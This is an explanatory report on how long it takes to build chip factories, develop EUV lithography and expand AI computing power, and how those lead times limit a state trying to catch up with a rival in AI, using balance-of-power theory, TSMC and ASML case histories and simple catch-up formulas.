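# Lead times for chip factories, compute clusters and AI talent as limits on internal balancing

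## What is internal balancing, and why does the time it takes matter?

Internal balancing is a state's attempt to counter a stronger rival by building up its own economy, industry and armed forces. The alternative is external balancing, which means finding allies. Both terms come from balance-of-power theory in international relations, which holds that states have no government above them to protect them, so they react when one of them grows too strong.

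A state that fears a rival's lead in artificial intelligence and responds by building up its own capabilities needs advanced chips, the factories and machines that make them, data centres, large amounts of electricity, and people who know how to use them. Most of these take years to create. Lead time is the time between deciding to acquire a capability and having it in use, and it limits how fast a state can catch up in AI, no matter how much its government is willing to spend.

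The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed structural realism, or neorealism, the best-known modern form of balance-of-power theory. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that when there are more than two great powers, states rely for their security on both their own internal efforts and alliances. When there are only two, neither has a third power of comparable strength to ally with, so each relies mostly on its internal efforts.

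Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States after the Soviet collapse, but conceded that his theory could not predict when. It covers the pressures on states, and how quickly a state responds depends on conditions inside and around it. He thought a balance that seemed slow to form in 2000 would look like the blink of an eye in historical perspective. That timescale is reasonable for a historian but of little use to a government whose rival pulls further ahead every year. Some of the delay can also come before any lead time begins. Waltz recalled the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said that calling for rearmament against Germany in 1935 would have cost his party the next election.

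Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, examined how great powers have balanced since 1816. They compared the powers' military capabilities with those of their relevant competitors, checked whether each power adopted the major military innovations of its day, and searched the diplomatic record for firm peacetime alliances against a rival. They found that the powers routinely matched their competitors' capabilities and promptly copied their innovations, but almost never formed firm peacetime coalitions. Where alliances did form, governments generally doubted that their own allies or their opponents' would come to help. If Parent and Rosato are right, a great power that falls behind in AI will mostly respond by building up its own military capabilities and copying its rivals' innovations.

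States may no longer be able to balance "promptly". For much of those two centuries, one industrial country could copy another's weapons fairly easily, but there is a serious argument that this is no longer true.

### Copying a battleship and copying a stealth fighter

Scholars had long assumed that latecomers enjoy what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness, because they avoid the leader's research costs and mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage exists only if the follower can acquire the industry and skills it needs to use a foreign design, and if the leader's know-how can be transferred. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used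 1,000 lines of software code, while the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each added part can conflict with the others, and engineers find most of the conflicts only by building and testing.

The knowledge they gain that way is mostly tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing and cannot fully write it down. Even the country that developed such knowledge can lose it. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to reproduce a material from its own nuclear warheads because few records survived and almost all the staff who had made it were gone. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

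Even good information may be useless without the right equipment. Soviet spies obtained details of how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union had. This is perhaps the closest of Gilli and Gilli's examples to the problem of making advanced chips.

Their main evidence is a comparison of two cases. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbine engines, an all-big-gun armament, and the firepower of two or three of its predecessors. It made every older battleship obsolete, including all of Germany's. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building its own. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, one of its naval leaders, feared that more expensive ships would break up the domestic coalition that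 paid for the fleet, and he obstructed German research on turbines. German yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, though they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903.

Germany copied the ship anyway, in three to five years. By 1910–11 its firms were making modern turbines, some better than British ones, and the steelmaker Krupp was producing six-inch armour about as effective as British eight-inch plate. By the figures Gilli and Gilli use, the two fleets had similar hit rates at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent for the British and 2.3 percent for the Germans.

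China had far more help in its effort to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States brought into service in 2005. Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters. China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia and Israel passed on know-how. Part of the science was also public. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) recounts that in 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections.

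China started work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s, tested it in 2010 and commissioned it in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, with underpowered engines and features at the sides and rear that make it easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion developing a combat aircraft engine between 2010 and 2015. An engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and as of 2018 the engineers had reportedly not found the cause.

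The United States took about twenty years to bring the F-22 from the start of the project into service, and China took about as long with the J-20. China was no slower than the United States, but the stolen data did not give it a shortcut. The J-20 was also only modestly cheaper, at an estimated $100–120 million per aircraft against $143 million for the F-22. This suggests a rule of thumb for very complex technology: a follower should expect to need about as much development time as the leader did. Two cases cannot establish such a rule, and they do not show that China cannot catch up. The verdict on the J-20 also describes the aircraft as it stood in early 2019.

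Political scientists mostly objected that a country with the political will can find a way. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli answered that some production techniques require long experience, however much a country wants them. China, for example, had been working on this type of jet engine since the 1980s. Andrea Gilli said that engineers and managers at defence companies largely agreed with him and Mauro.

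Horowitz and Pasandideh responded in the journal that had printed the article, and Gilli and Gilli replied (*Correspondence*, 2019). Michael Horowitz had a stake in the debate because the original article had quoted his earlier work for the view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and for a warning that closer ties with the commercial sector could make military technology increasingly "lootable".

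Commercial ties are also where the analogy between fighters and AI is weakest. Gilli and Gilli hold that arms production has become so specialised that a country's civilian industry no longer helps it much. But civilian industry produces AI processors, and a state can buy them as long as their makers are willing and allowed to sell. If a state wants to make the processors itself, the points about tacit knowledge and precision machines apply fairly well.

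### What a state needs for AI

A chip is an electronic circuit on a small piece of silicon. Factories make many chips at once on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. A process node is a generation of this technology. Nodes are labelled in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more circuitry into the same area, although the label no longer measures any single feature of the chip. An AI processor is a chip built to train and run AI models, which mostly means multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known American AI processors, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese one. A processor package holds one or more dies alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory dies piled on top of one another to supply data quickly. Without fast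 memory, the processor is idle much of the time. A compute cluster is a group of many processors, networked in one or more data centres to work on a single task, and a large one can draw as much electricity as a city. Talent here means the people who run the factories, design the chips or develop the models.

Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, to add up processors of different makes. One H100e is the rated arithmetic performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022, so a processor with half that performance counts as 0.5. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and networking. A million H100e of chips with slow memory will do less useful work than the same amount with fast memory.

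Each of these inputs is of little use without the others. A state with plenty of processor dies but no HBM can finish few processors, and it can't run the finished ones without spare electricity.

### Two formulas for catching up

Suppose the leader's output of AI computing power grows by a factor *g* every year, and the rival needs *L* years to reach the level the leader has today. The leader does not wait. By the time the rival arrives, the leader's output has multiplied by *g* a total of *L* times, so the leader is then ahead by a factor of

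*g*^*L*

To illustrate with invented numbers, if output triples every year (*g* = 3) and the rival needs four years (*L* = 4), the leader is ahead by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the rival needs only three years, the factor falls to 27, because each year of delay triples the lead.

The same four-year delay would matter much less in a slow-moving technology. If the leader's output grew by 10 percent a year (*g* = 1.1), it would be about 1.46 times that of a rival four years behind. This may be part of why Germany's delay of three to five years in matching the *Dreadnought* did it so little lasting damage, and why a delay of that length in AI could be far more serious.

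The first formula only describes the moment when the rival reaches an old target. A rival that wants to draw level has to grow faster than the leader, and for how long is a separate calculation. Let the leader start *R* times ahead, and let the rival's output grow by a factor *h* a year. Every year the leader's advantage shrinks by the factor *h*/*g*. After *t* years it is *R* divided by (*h*/*g*)^*t*, and parity comes when that equals 1. Solving for *t* gives

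*t* = ln *R* / ln(*h*/*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a leader 25 times ahead whose output doubles every year, and a rival whose output quadruples (*R* = 25, *g* = 2, *h* = 4). Parity takes 3.22 / 0.69, or about 4.6 years. If the rival merely triples its output every year, the answer is 7.9 years. At a factor of 2.2 a year it is almost 34. And if *h* is no greater than *g*, parity never comes: at equal growth rates the leader stays 25 times ahead for good, and with slower growth the rival falls further back.

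The starting gap matters less than one might guess. In the first example, a windfall that halved the leader's advantage overnight, from 25 to 12.5, would bring parity forward by one year. Stolen designs or a lucky purchase can provide such a windfall, but sustained growth requires factories.

Lead time also matters in this second calculation, and it delays parity by more than its own length. Suppose the rival must first spend three years building factories, during which its output does not grow while the leader's keeps doubling every year. The gap widens from a factor of 25 to a factor of 200 before the rival's output starts to grow. Closing it then takes 7.6 years, so the rival reaches parity after 10.6 years instead of 4.6. Three years of construction delay parity by six years because the rival must also make up the ground the leader gained during them.

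Both formulas are simplifications, because real growth rates change from year to year and a new factory adds nothing until it opens and then a great deal. Equal capability may also be the wrong goal. Waltz pointed out that nuclear parity requires only that each side can strike back after an attack, even if their arsenals are unequal. It is an open question whether AI has a similar threshold, beyond which more computing power adds little to a state's security. If AI has no such threshold, the state whose computing power grows faster has the advantage.

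### The critical path, and what a stockpile does

Much of the work on separate projects can happen at the same time, so the total time can be less than the sum of their lead times. Planners therefore look for the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest time in which all the work can be finished.

In another invented case, a chip factory takes five years: two for construction, one to install the machines, and two to raise the yield (the share of dies that work) to a useful level. The cluster that will use the chips needs a data centre, which takes two years, and a power line, which takes three. Work on both can start on the same day as the factory, so both will be ready and idle when the first good chips arrive. Paying extra to finish the power line a year early would not open the cluster any sooner, and a one-year delay to the line would do no harm. A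 one-year delay in delivering the chipmaking machines, however, would move the opening from year five to year six. A state that wants to slow a rival, for instance through export controls (rules that require a licence, often refused, to sell listed goods or know-how abroad), therefore does much better to target a step on the critical path. The critical path can change, though. If the power line slips by three years, it takes six in all, and the cluster cannot open until year six even if the chips are ready in year five.

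Money shortens some steps more than others. A government can speed up construction by putting more crews on a site, but learning by trial and error is harder to speed up because engineers need the result of one test before they know what to try next. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to this kind of step. Their example, the J-20 fighter, shows what can happen when such a step runs late. China had the airframe before it had the engine meant for it, so it flew early J-20s with Russian engines and then put the aircraft into service with older Chinese ones. This kind of substitution lets a state proceed without waiting for the delayed part, but it reduces performance.

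A state can also complete the slow steps before it needs the result. According to Waltz, Japan did this with nuclear weapons. A secret 1969 Foreign Ministry report set out a policy of not having them for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to produce them. Waltz thought that by 2000 Japan was months or less from a nuclear capability.

A stockpile, by contrast, delays a shortage without shortening any step. If a state loses access to foreign chips, needs five years to replace them with its own, and has three years' supply in store, its clusters can run normally for three years. An outside observer in the second year could easily conclude that the cut-off had failed, or that domestic industry had already caught up. The shortage begins in year four, or sooner if demand is growing. If use doubles annually, three years' supply at the first year's rate lasts only two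 years, with one unit used in the first year and two in the second.

Stockpiled chipmaking machines are useful for longer than stockpiled chips, which can each fill only one socket, because a machine bought before a cut-off can keep producing chips for years if its owner can find spare parts and people to service it. Judging China's effort since 2019 therefore requires checking whether each new processor's dies and memory, and the machines used to make them, were made in China or bought abroad while that was still possible.

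## How long does it take to build a leading-edge chip factory and make it work?

A leading-edge fab is a factory that makes chips in volume on the most advanced manufacturing processes. A company that already knows the process needs roughly three to five years to build one and bring it to full output. This estimate comes from C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said the total rises to five to seven years if the company also has to develop a new process node. Wei gave the first estimate when asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's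 plan to build his own chip factories, and TSMC has an obvious interest in making such plans look slow. But past projects mostly support his estimates.

### From an empty site to the first wafer

Suitable sites are scarce. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a modern fab needs a large plot with very little vibration, around five million gallons of water a day, as much electricity as 50,000 homes, a nearby international airport, and land close by for suppliers of gases and chemicals.

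Permits can take longer than the building work. In the United States, a project that counts as a "major federal action" needs an environmental review, and a federal subsidy may be enough to qualify a project. Reviews that ended in a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, though this covers projects of every kind. Air-quality permits for some large projects can take 12 to 18 months.

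TSMC then builds in three phases, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Contractors first put up the shell, with its foundations, steel frame and outer walls. Next they install the power, the pipes and the cleanroom, a hall with air so clean that almost no dust settles on the wafers. Finally they connect the chipmaking machines, which the industry calls tools. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported figures on large fabs from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour and can hold 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, or some 100,000 in all. It costs more than $20 billion, of which only $4 billion to $6 billion is for the building. Most of the rest pays for tools, which the company has to order long before the cleanroom is ready, above all the lithography machines that print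 the circuit patterns.

Once the tools are running, engineers still have to qualify the process. They send test wafers through it, measure the results and adjust the machines until the chips reliably meet their specification. Manufacturers often sell some early output, called "risk production", before qualification is finished. For its next node, A14, TSMC plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

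Each wafer is also slow to make. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and typically spends three to five months in the fab. Cutting it up, packaging the dies with their memory and testing the result take another month or two. A customer who orders an AI processor may wait half a year for it, even if the fab has free capacity. The delay also slows engineers, who may not know for months how a change to an early step affected the finished chip, although they can inspect wafers along the way and run many experiments at once.

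### Why a finished factory may produce very little

A new fab usually starts with a low yield. The simplest model of yield is

*Y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

where *Y* is the share of dies that work, *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of one die in square centimetres. The average die has *D* × *A* defects. If defects land at random, the chance that a particular die has none is exp(−*D* × *A*), and in this model a single defect is enough to ruin it.

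| Die area | Yield at *D* = 0.1 | Yield at *D* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 30% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

A phone chip is about 1 cm² in area, and the largest AI dies are close to 8 cm². Tripling the defect density reduces the output of working phone chips by about a sixth and of working AI dies by four fifths. This is one reason a fab can be good enough to make phone chips well before it is good enough to make AI processors.

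Suppose a fab has room to start 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer holds about 65 dies of 8 cm². At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², it makes around 580,000 good dies a month. In the first months after the building is finished, though, perhaps only a quarter of the tools are running and the defect density is 0.3. The fab then starts 5,000 wafers a month, gets about six good dies from each, and makes some 30,000 good dies a month, a twentieth of its eventual output.

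The formula somewhat underestimates how many large dies are usable. Defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number scattered evenly. Designers also add spare circuits or sell partly defective chips as slower models. The formula leaves out faults that affect every die the same way, such as a layer that is consistently too thin, and these can be the main problem early on.

To raise the yield, engineers trace failures back to a particular machine, material or step, change something, and check whether it helped. Much of the skill this takes is the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli wrote about. More wafers give the engineers more failures to study, so they learn faster at a fab with plenty of orders.

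### Why Taiwan builds in half the time

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, said building a fab in the West takes twice as long and costs twice as much as in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's totals as 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Blaschitz also said one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. These figures cover the time from the start of permitting and design until the fab could begin processing wafers.

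VerWey found that 635 fabs built on new sites around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permitting.

| Source | Counted from | Counted to | Taiwan | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, in Tom's Hardware | Permitting and design | Fab could start wafers | 19 months | – | 34 months | 38 months |
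| Exyte, construction only | Start of construction | Fab could start wafers | 13 months | – | 24 months | 24 months |
| VerWey, 2010–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 21 months | 22 months | – | 30 months |

VerWey's times are six to eight months longer than Exyte's, which cover construction alone, perhaps because he measured until production began. The samples and years also differ. Neither source includes the ramp, so Wei's one or two years are additional to both.

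In Exyte's figures, a chip factory takes 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. Construction accounts for eleven of those months. Permits, which people often blame for the gap, and design together account for the other eight. Builders in Taiwan work around the clock and have had a lot of practice. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings show half as much as Western ones, because the crews do the work every day and don't need the detail.

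VerWey's data fit this explanation. The United States built 55 new fabs in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while its average construction time rose from 665 to 918 days. China went from 75 new fabs in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days to 675. Rules and the fabs themselves also changed over those years, so practice can't explain all of the change in construction times. China built very large fabs faster than anyone else, but foreign companies owned and ran most of the advanced ones, so its construction speed is weak evidence of how quickly Chinese firms can master a leading-edge process.

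### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, planning to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. By December 2022 the first tools were arriving, and TSMC (2022) still expected the fab to open in 2024 and a second in 2026. In July 2023 the company postponed the first fab to 2025. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said too few workers in the area knew how to install such specialised equipment, and TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan.

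The fab began volume production in late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. That was ahead of the revised schedule, and about four and a half years after the announcement, three and a half after construction began and two after the first tools arrived. Production therefore started only slightly later than TSMC had originally planned. Most of the extra time compared with Taiwan was already in the original plan.

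Some of the reasons are the ones Exyte gave. Patel and colleagues found that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law sets a maximum time for certain approvals. TSMC also had to bring its way of working to Arizona. In Taiwan it hires each contractor separately, directs the work itself, and can get almost anything it needs within an hour. Three of the five main construction firms in Arizona came over from Taiwan, but most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials had not set up there by late 2025. The Arizona fab buys its gases from Linde, whereas TSMC runs its own supply in Taiwan. When Linde's plant had an outage, impure gas reached the production line and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

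Early yields at TSMC Arizona were surprisingly good. In October 2024 its head said they were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point to two advantages behind that figure. TSMC had been running the same 4 nm process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so Arizona received a process that already worked. Most of Arizona's early chips were also small, around 1 cm², while fabs in Tainan were making Nvidia dies of nearly 8 cm². As the table of yields shows, the same defect density ruins a much smaller share of small dies. The result is good evidence that TSMC can move a mature process abroad, but much weaker evidence about how fast anyone could develop one there.

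The later Arizona fabs have not obviously gone faster. The second was already under construction in December 2022. TSMC first planned to open it in 2026, then in 2028, and in January 2026 moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was complete by April 2026, and Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that its tools would arrive in the last quarter of the year. If TSMC keeps to that schedule, the second fab will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction to volume output, a year longer than the first. Some of that time was probably TSMC's choice, since it adjusts its schedule to demand.

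TSMC broke ground on a third fab in April 2025 and expects to start moving tools into it in September 2027, about 29 months later. The first fab reached that stage in less than two years. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The company is building more fabs at once in Arizona, which raises total output even if no single fab is finished sooner.

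TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That is less than two years, and less time than Wei's rule of thumb gives for construction alone. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows how much longer a project can take when it lacks customers. Samsung announced the fab in November 2021 and aimed to open it in the second half of 2024. It missed that date by years, then sharply sped up construction after Tesla placed a large order (CNews, *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов*, 2026). By November 2026, Samsung planned to begin trial operations in December and mass production in 2027 (Free Press Journal, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December*,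 2026). It will still have to reach a competitive yield on its 2 nm process, which Liang, in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (2026), treats as the test of the whole project.

### Why chipmakers hesitate to expand

A chipmaker that starts building a fab today is betting on demand three to five years from now. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes how the industry last misjudged demand. During the shortage that followed the start of the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses. Repeated booms and busts have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three large ones.

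TSMC and the main memory companies were cautious about AI. They invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a surge of spending on AI chips. As late as January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company.

Wei said in July that each customer tries to be honest in its forecasts, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive expects to win. TSMC therefore also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

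This caution looks sensible for a company that would have to pay for empty fabs, but it meant that nobody could meet demand quickly when it proved real. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could make. Its 3 nm lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity early that year and near or above 100 percent by the end, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and did not get it. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

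Until recently AI companies could avoid this limit. The world's output of AI computing power grew more than threefold a year, although TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's October earnings call. AI firms outbid phone makers for production slots, and newer chips did more computing per wafer. But the number of phone chips they can displace is limited. TSMC has also been converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, which adds 3 nm capacity faster than building a new fab but reduces 5 nm capacity.

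CNAS calls chip production the tightest overall constraint on American AI companies in 2026, with memory and logic dies both short. The main constraint varied by company, though, and Microsoft was more worried about electricity in late 2025. Much of the evidence for the chip shortage comes from executives, who may want investors to hear that demand is enormous, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. Rental prices are stronger evidence, because an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though chips that old normally become much cheaper.

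Even the United States, which leads in AI and has the world's best chipmaker as its supplier, was waiting for fabs in 2026. Five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion between them that year, most of it on AI infrastructure, and still could not buy all the chips they wanted. TSMC has responded by raising its own investment for the year to $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined, but it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

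### What money and political will can shorten

A government can save the most time before construction begins. If it guarantees orders or agrees to cover losses, the chipmaker no longer has to wait for proof of demand, and Samsung's experience in Taylor suggests that this wait can last years. The state could end up paying for capacity nobody needs, but it may accept that risk if it regards AI chips as a matter of security.

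Governments can also speed up permitting if they choose to. Taiwan sets time limits on it, and the United States has exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessments. Singapore goes further by preparing sites in advance. VerWey describes industrial estates there that already have power and roads, and some that have finished buildings designed to control vibration, so a chipmaker can skip much of the early work. Paying for night shifts can also speed up construction, but a country that rarely builds fabs will still lack experienced crews for its first few.

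By Exyte's figures, a chip factory takes 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. If the output of AI computing power triples every year, it grows almost sixfold in that time.

Money speeds up the work less once the tools are installed. It can pay for more test wafers, better inspection machines and experienced engineers, if they are willing to come. A fab can also rush a few urgent wafers ahead of the others, which delays the rest. But trial and error still takes time. Wei said that subsidies were welcome, but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust mattered more. He was talking about his competitors, but Samsung has both money and decades of experience, and its yield in Texas is still in doubt.

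The fastest figures, 19 months to build and a year to ramp, add up to a little over two and a half years. That is about the shortest time a state could hope for, and it assumes builders as experienced as Taiwan's, tools that arrive on time and a process that already works somewhere else. Without such a process, the better guide is the five to seven years that TSMC allows for a new node, starting with the engineers who made the previous one work.

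## Why do lithography machines take so long to develop and replace?

Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips, are the hardest tools in a fab for a country to replace once foreign makers stop selling to it. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which prints with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997, and the first products with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

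Chipmakers allowed to buy these machines can wait more than two years for delivery when demand is high. A country barred from buying them has to develop its own, which took ASML nine years from the start of its programme to its first prototypes, and another thirteen to turn those into machines that could print wafers day and night in a factory. China already has an EUV prototype, so the debate over its progress is mostly about how long that last stage will take.

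### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, which is a master copy of the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. A light-sensitive coating on the wafer, called photoresist, changes where the light hits it, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. A fab repeats this for dozens of layers.

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

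*k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a range of angles the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the chipmaker's process and is rarely much below 0.3. ASML's standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an aperture of 0.33. With *k* at 0.32, the formula gives 13 nm, which is the resolution the company publishes. Its newest machines have an aperture of 0.55 and reach 8 nm.

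The previous generation uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm. The best of these machines, called immersion DUV, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives 46 nm, and chipmakers can push that to just under 40 nm. For anything finer, they have to make a single layer in several exposures (multipatterning), which takes longer and lowers yield. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its 7 nm chips this way.

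EUV light can print such fine layers in one exposure, but it is hard to make and harder to steer. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the technology, the light source fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum, where a laser hits each one twice, at a rate of 50,000 droplets a second. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. At around 200,000 °C, the plasma gives off light at the right wavelength. *EUV lithography revisited* (Laser Focus World, 2019) describes the laser as the most powerful ever made in serial production.

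Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors would absorb the light too. EUV mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and the layers are spaced so that the reflections add up. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent remains (0.7^10), which is a large part of why the source has to be so powerful.

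The mask is also a mirror. It sits on one moving stage and the wafer on another, and the two move in sync while a narrow strip of light sweeps over the pattern. The optics shrink the image to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Each layer also has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay".

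### Why each part has so few makers

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys most of its parts. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The droplet generators and some of the sensors and stages come from the United States. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, counts 5,100 suppliers, and more than 100,000 components in each machine.

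Zeiss and Trumpf were already among the world's leaders in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, and a newcomer would have to build up that experience. A second maker of EUV mirrors would also have to invest for years to compete for a single customer, which buys parts for only a few dozen machines a year and already has a supplier. It isn't surprising that nobody has tried this as a commercial venture.

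ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics, and the subsidiary works only with ASML. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company that makes its light sources. A country that wants to build its own machine therefore has to recreate much of the supply chain as well, and a single missing input can hold up the rest. Even for DUV machines, for example, Chinese firms make less than 1 percent of the photoresist, and they have barely begun research on the EUV kind.

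### Twenty-two years from programme to product

| Year | ASML's EUV programme |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Programme begins |
| 2001 | A small team starts building a prototype |
| 2006 | First prototypes go to research centres in Belgium and New York State |
| 2008 | One of them makes the first full-size test chips |
| 2010 | First pre-production machine goes to Samsung |
| 2013 | First production machine ships |
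| 2018 | Chipmakers begin to invest heavily in the machines |
| 2019 | First products with EUV-made chips go on sale |

Jos Benschop, who started the programme at ASML, once predicted volume production in 2006. He later admitted that he had been 13 years out.

ASML had expected the optics to be the biggest problem, but Zeiss solved it fairly early. The light source took much longer. Early tests went well enough that the team thought it might be easier than expected, but for years its power fell far short of what ASML had promised customers. The source needed to produce about 250 watts for a machine to expose 125 wafers an hour. With much less than that, EUV was too slow to be worth its price.

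Chipmakers also had to learn to use the machines. Benschop said this took them one or two process nodes, during which they improved the masks, photoresists and chip-design software, each of which affected the others. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for ASML's research and took stakes in the company, so ASML had three of the world's best chipmakers running wafers on unfinished machines and reporting problems. Nikon and Canon, its main rivals in older lithography, never made a commercially viable EUV machine.

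ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The Chinese government could easily afford that, so a lack of money is unlikely to be delaying it.

### How long buyers wait

ASML (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It planned to increase both by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Both increases together would raise capacity to about 110 EUV and 220 immersion DUV machines a year.

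ASML's capacity to make EUV machines has grown slowly so far. In 2022 it was trying to go from 40 machines a year to around 60, so its capacity in 2026 is only slightly above a target it set four years earlier. This is partly because chipmakers held back investment in 2023 and 2024. But the head of ASML's EUV factory said in 2022 that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand, more than hiring people or building cleanrooms. The mirrors used in the machines take months to make.

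The wait for a machine has grown sharply since 2025. In the second and third quarters of that year, ASML received just under €11 billion of new orders and sold machines worth just over €11 billion, so its order book was not growing (ASML, 2025). A year later, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that planned capacity would fall short of customers' demand in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers were eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

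A chipmaker without a place in the queue in October 2026 could therefore have to wait until 2029 for an EUV machine, unless ASML expands faster or other buyers drop out. Building a fab takes about as long, so a company that orders its machines when it breaks ground may now still be waiting for them when the building is finished.

### China's EUV prototype and light sources

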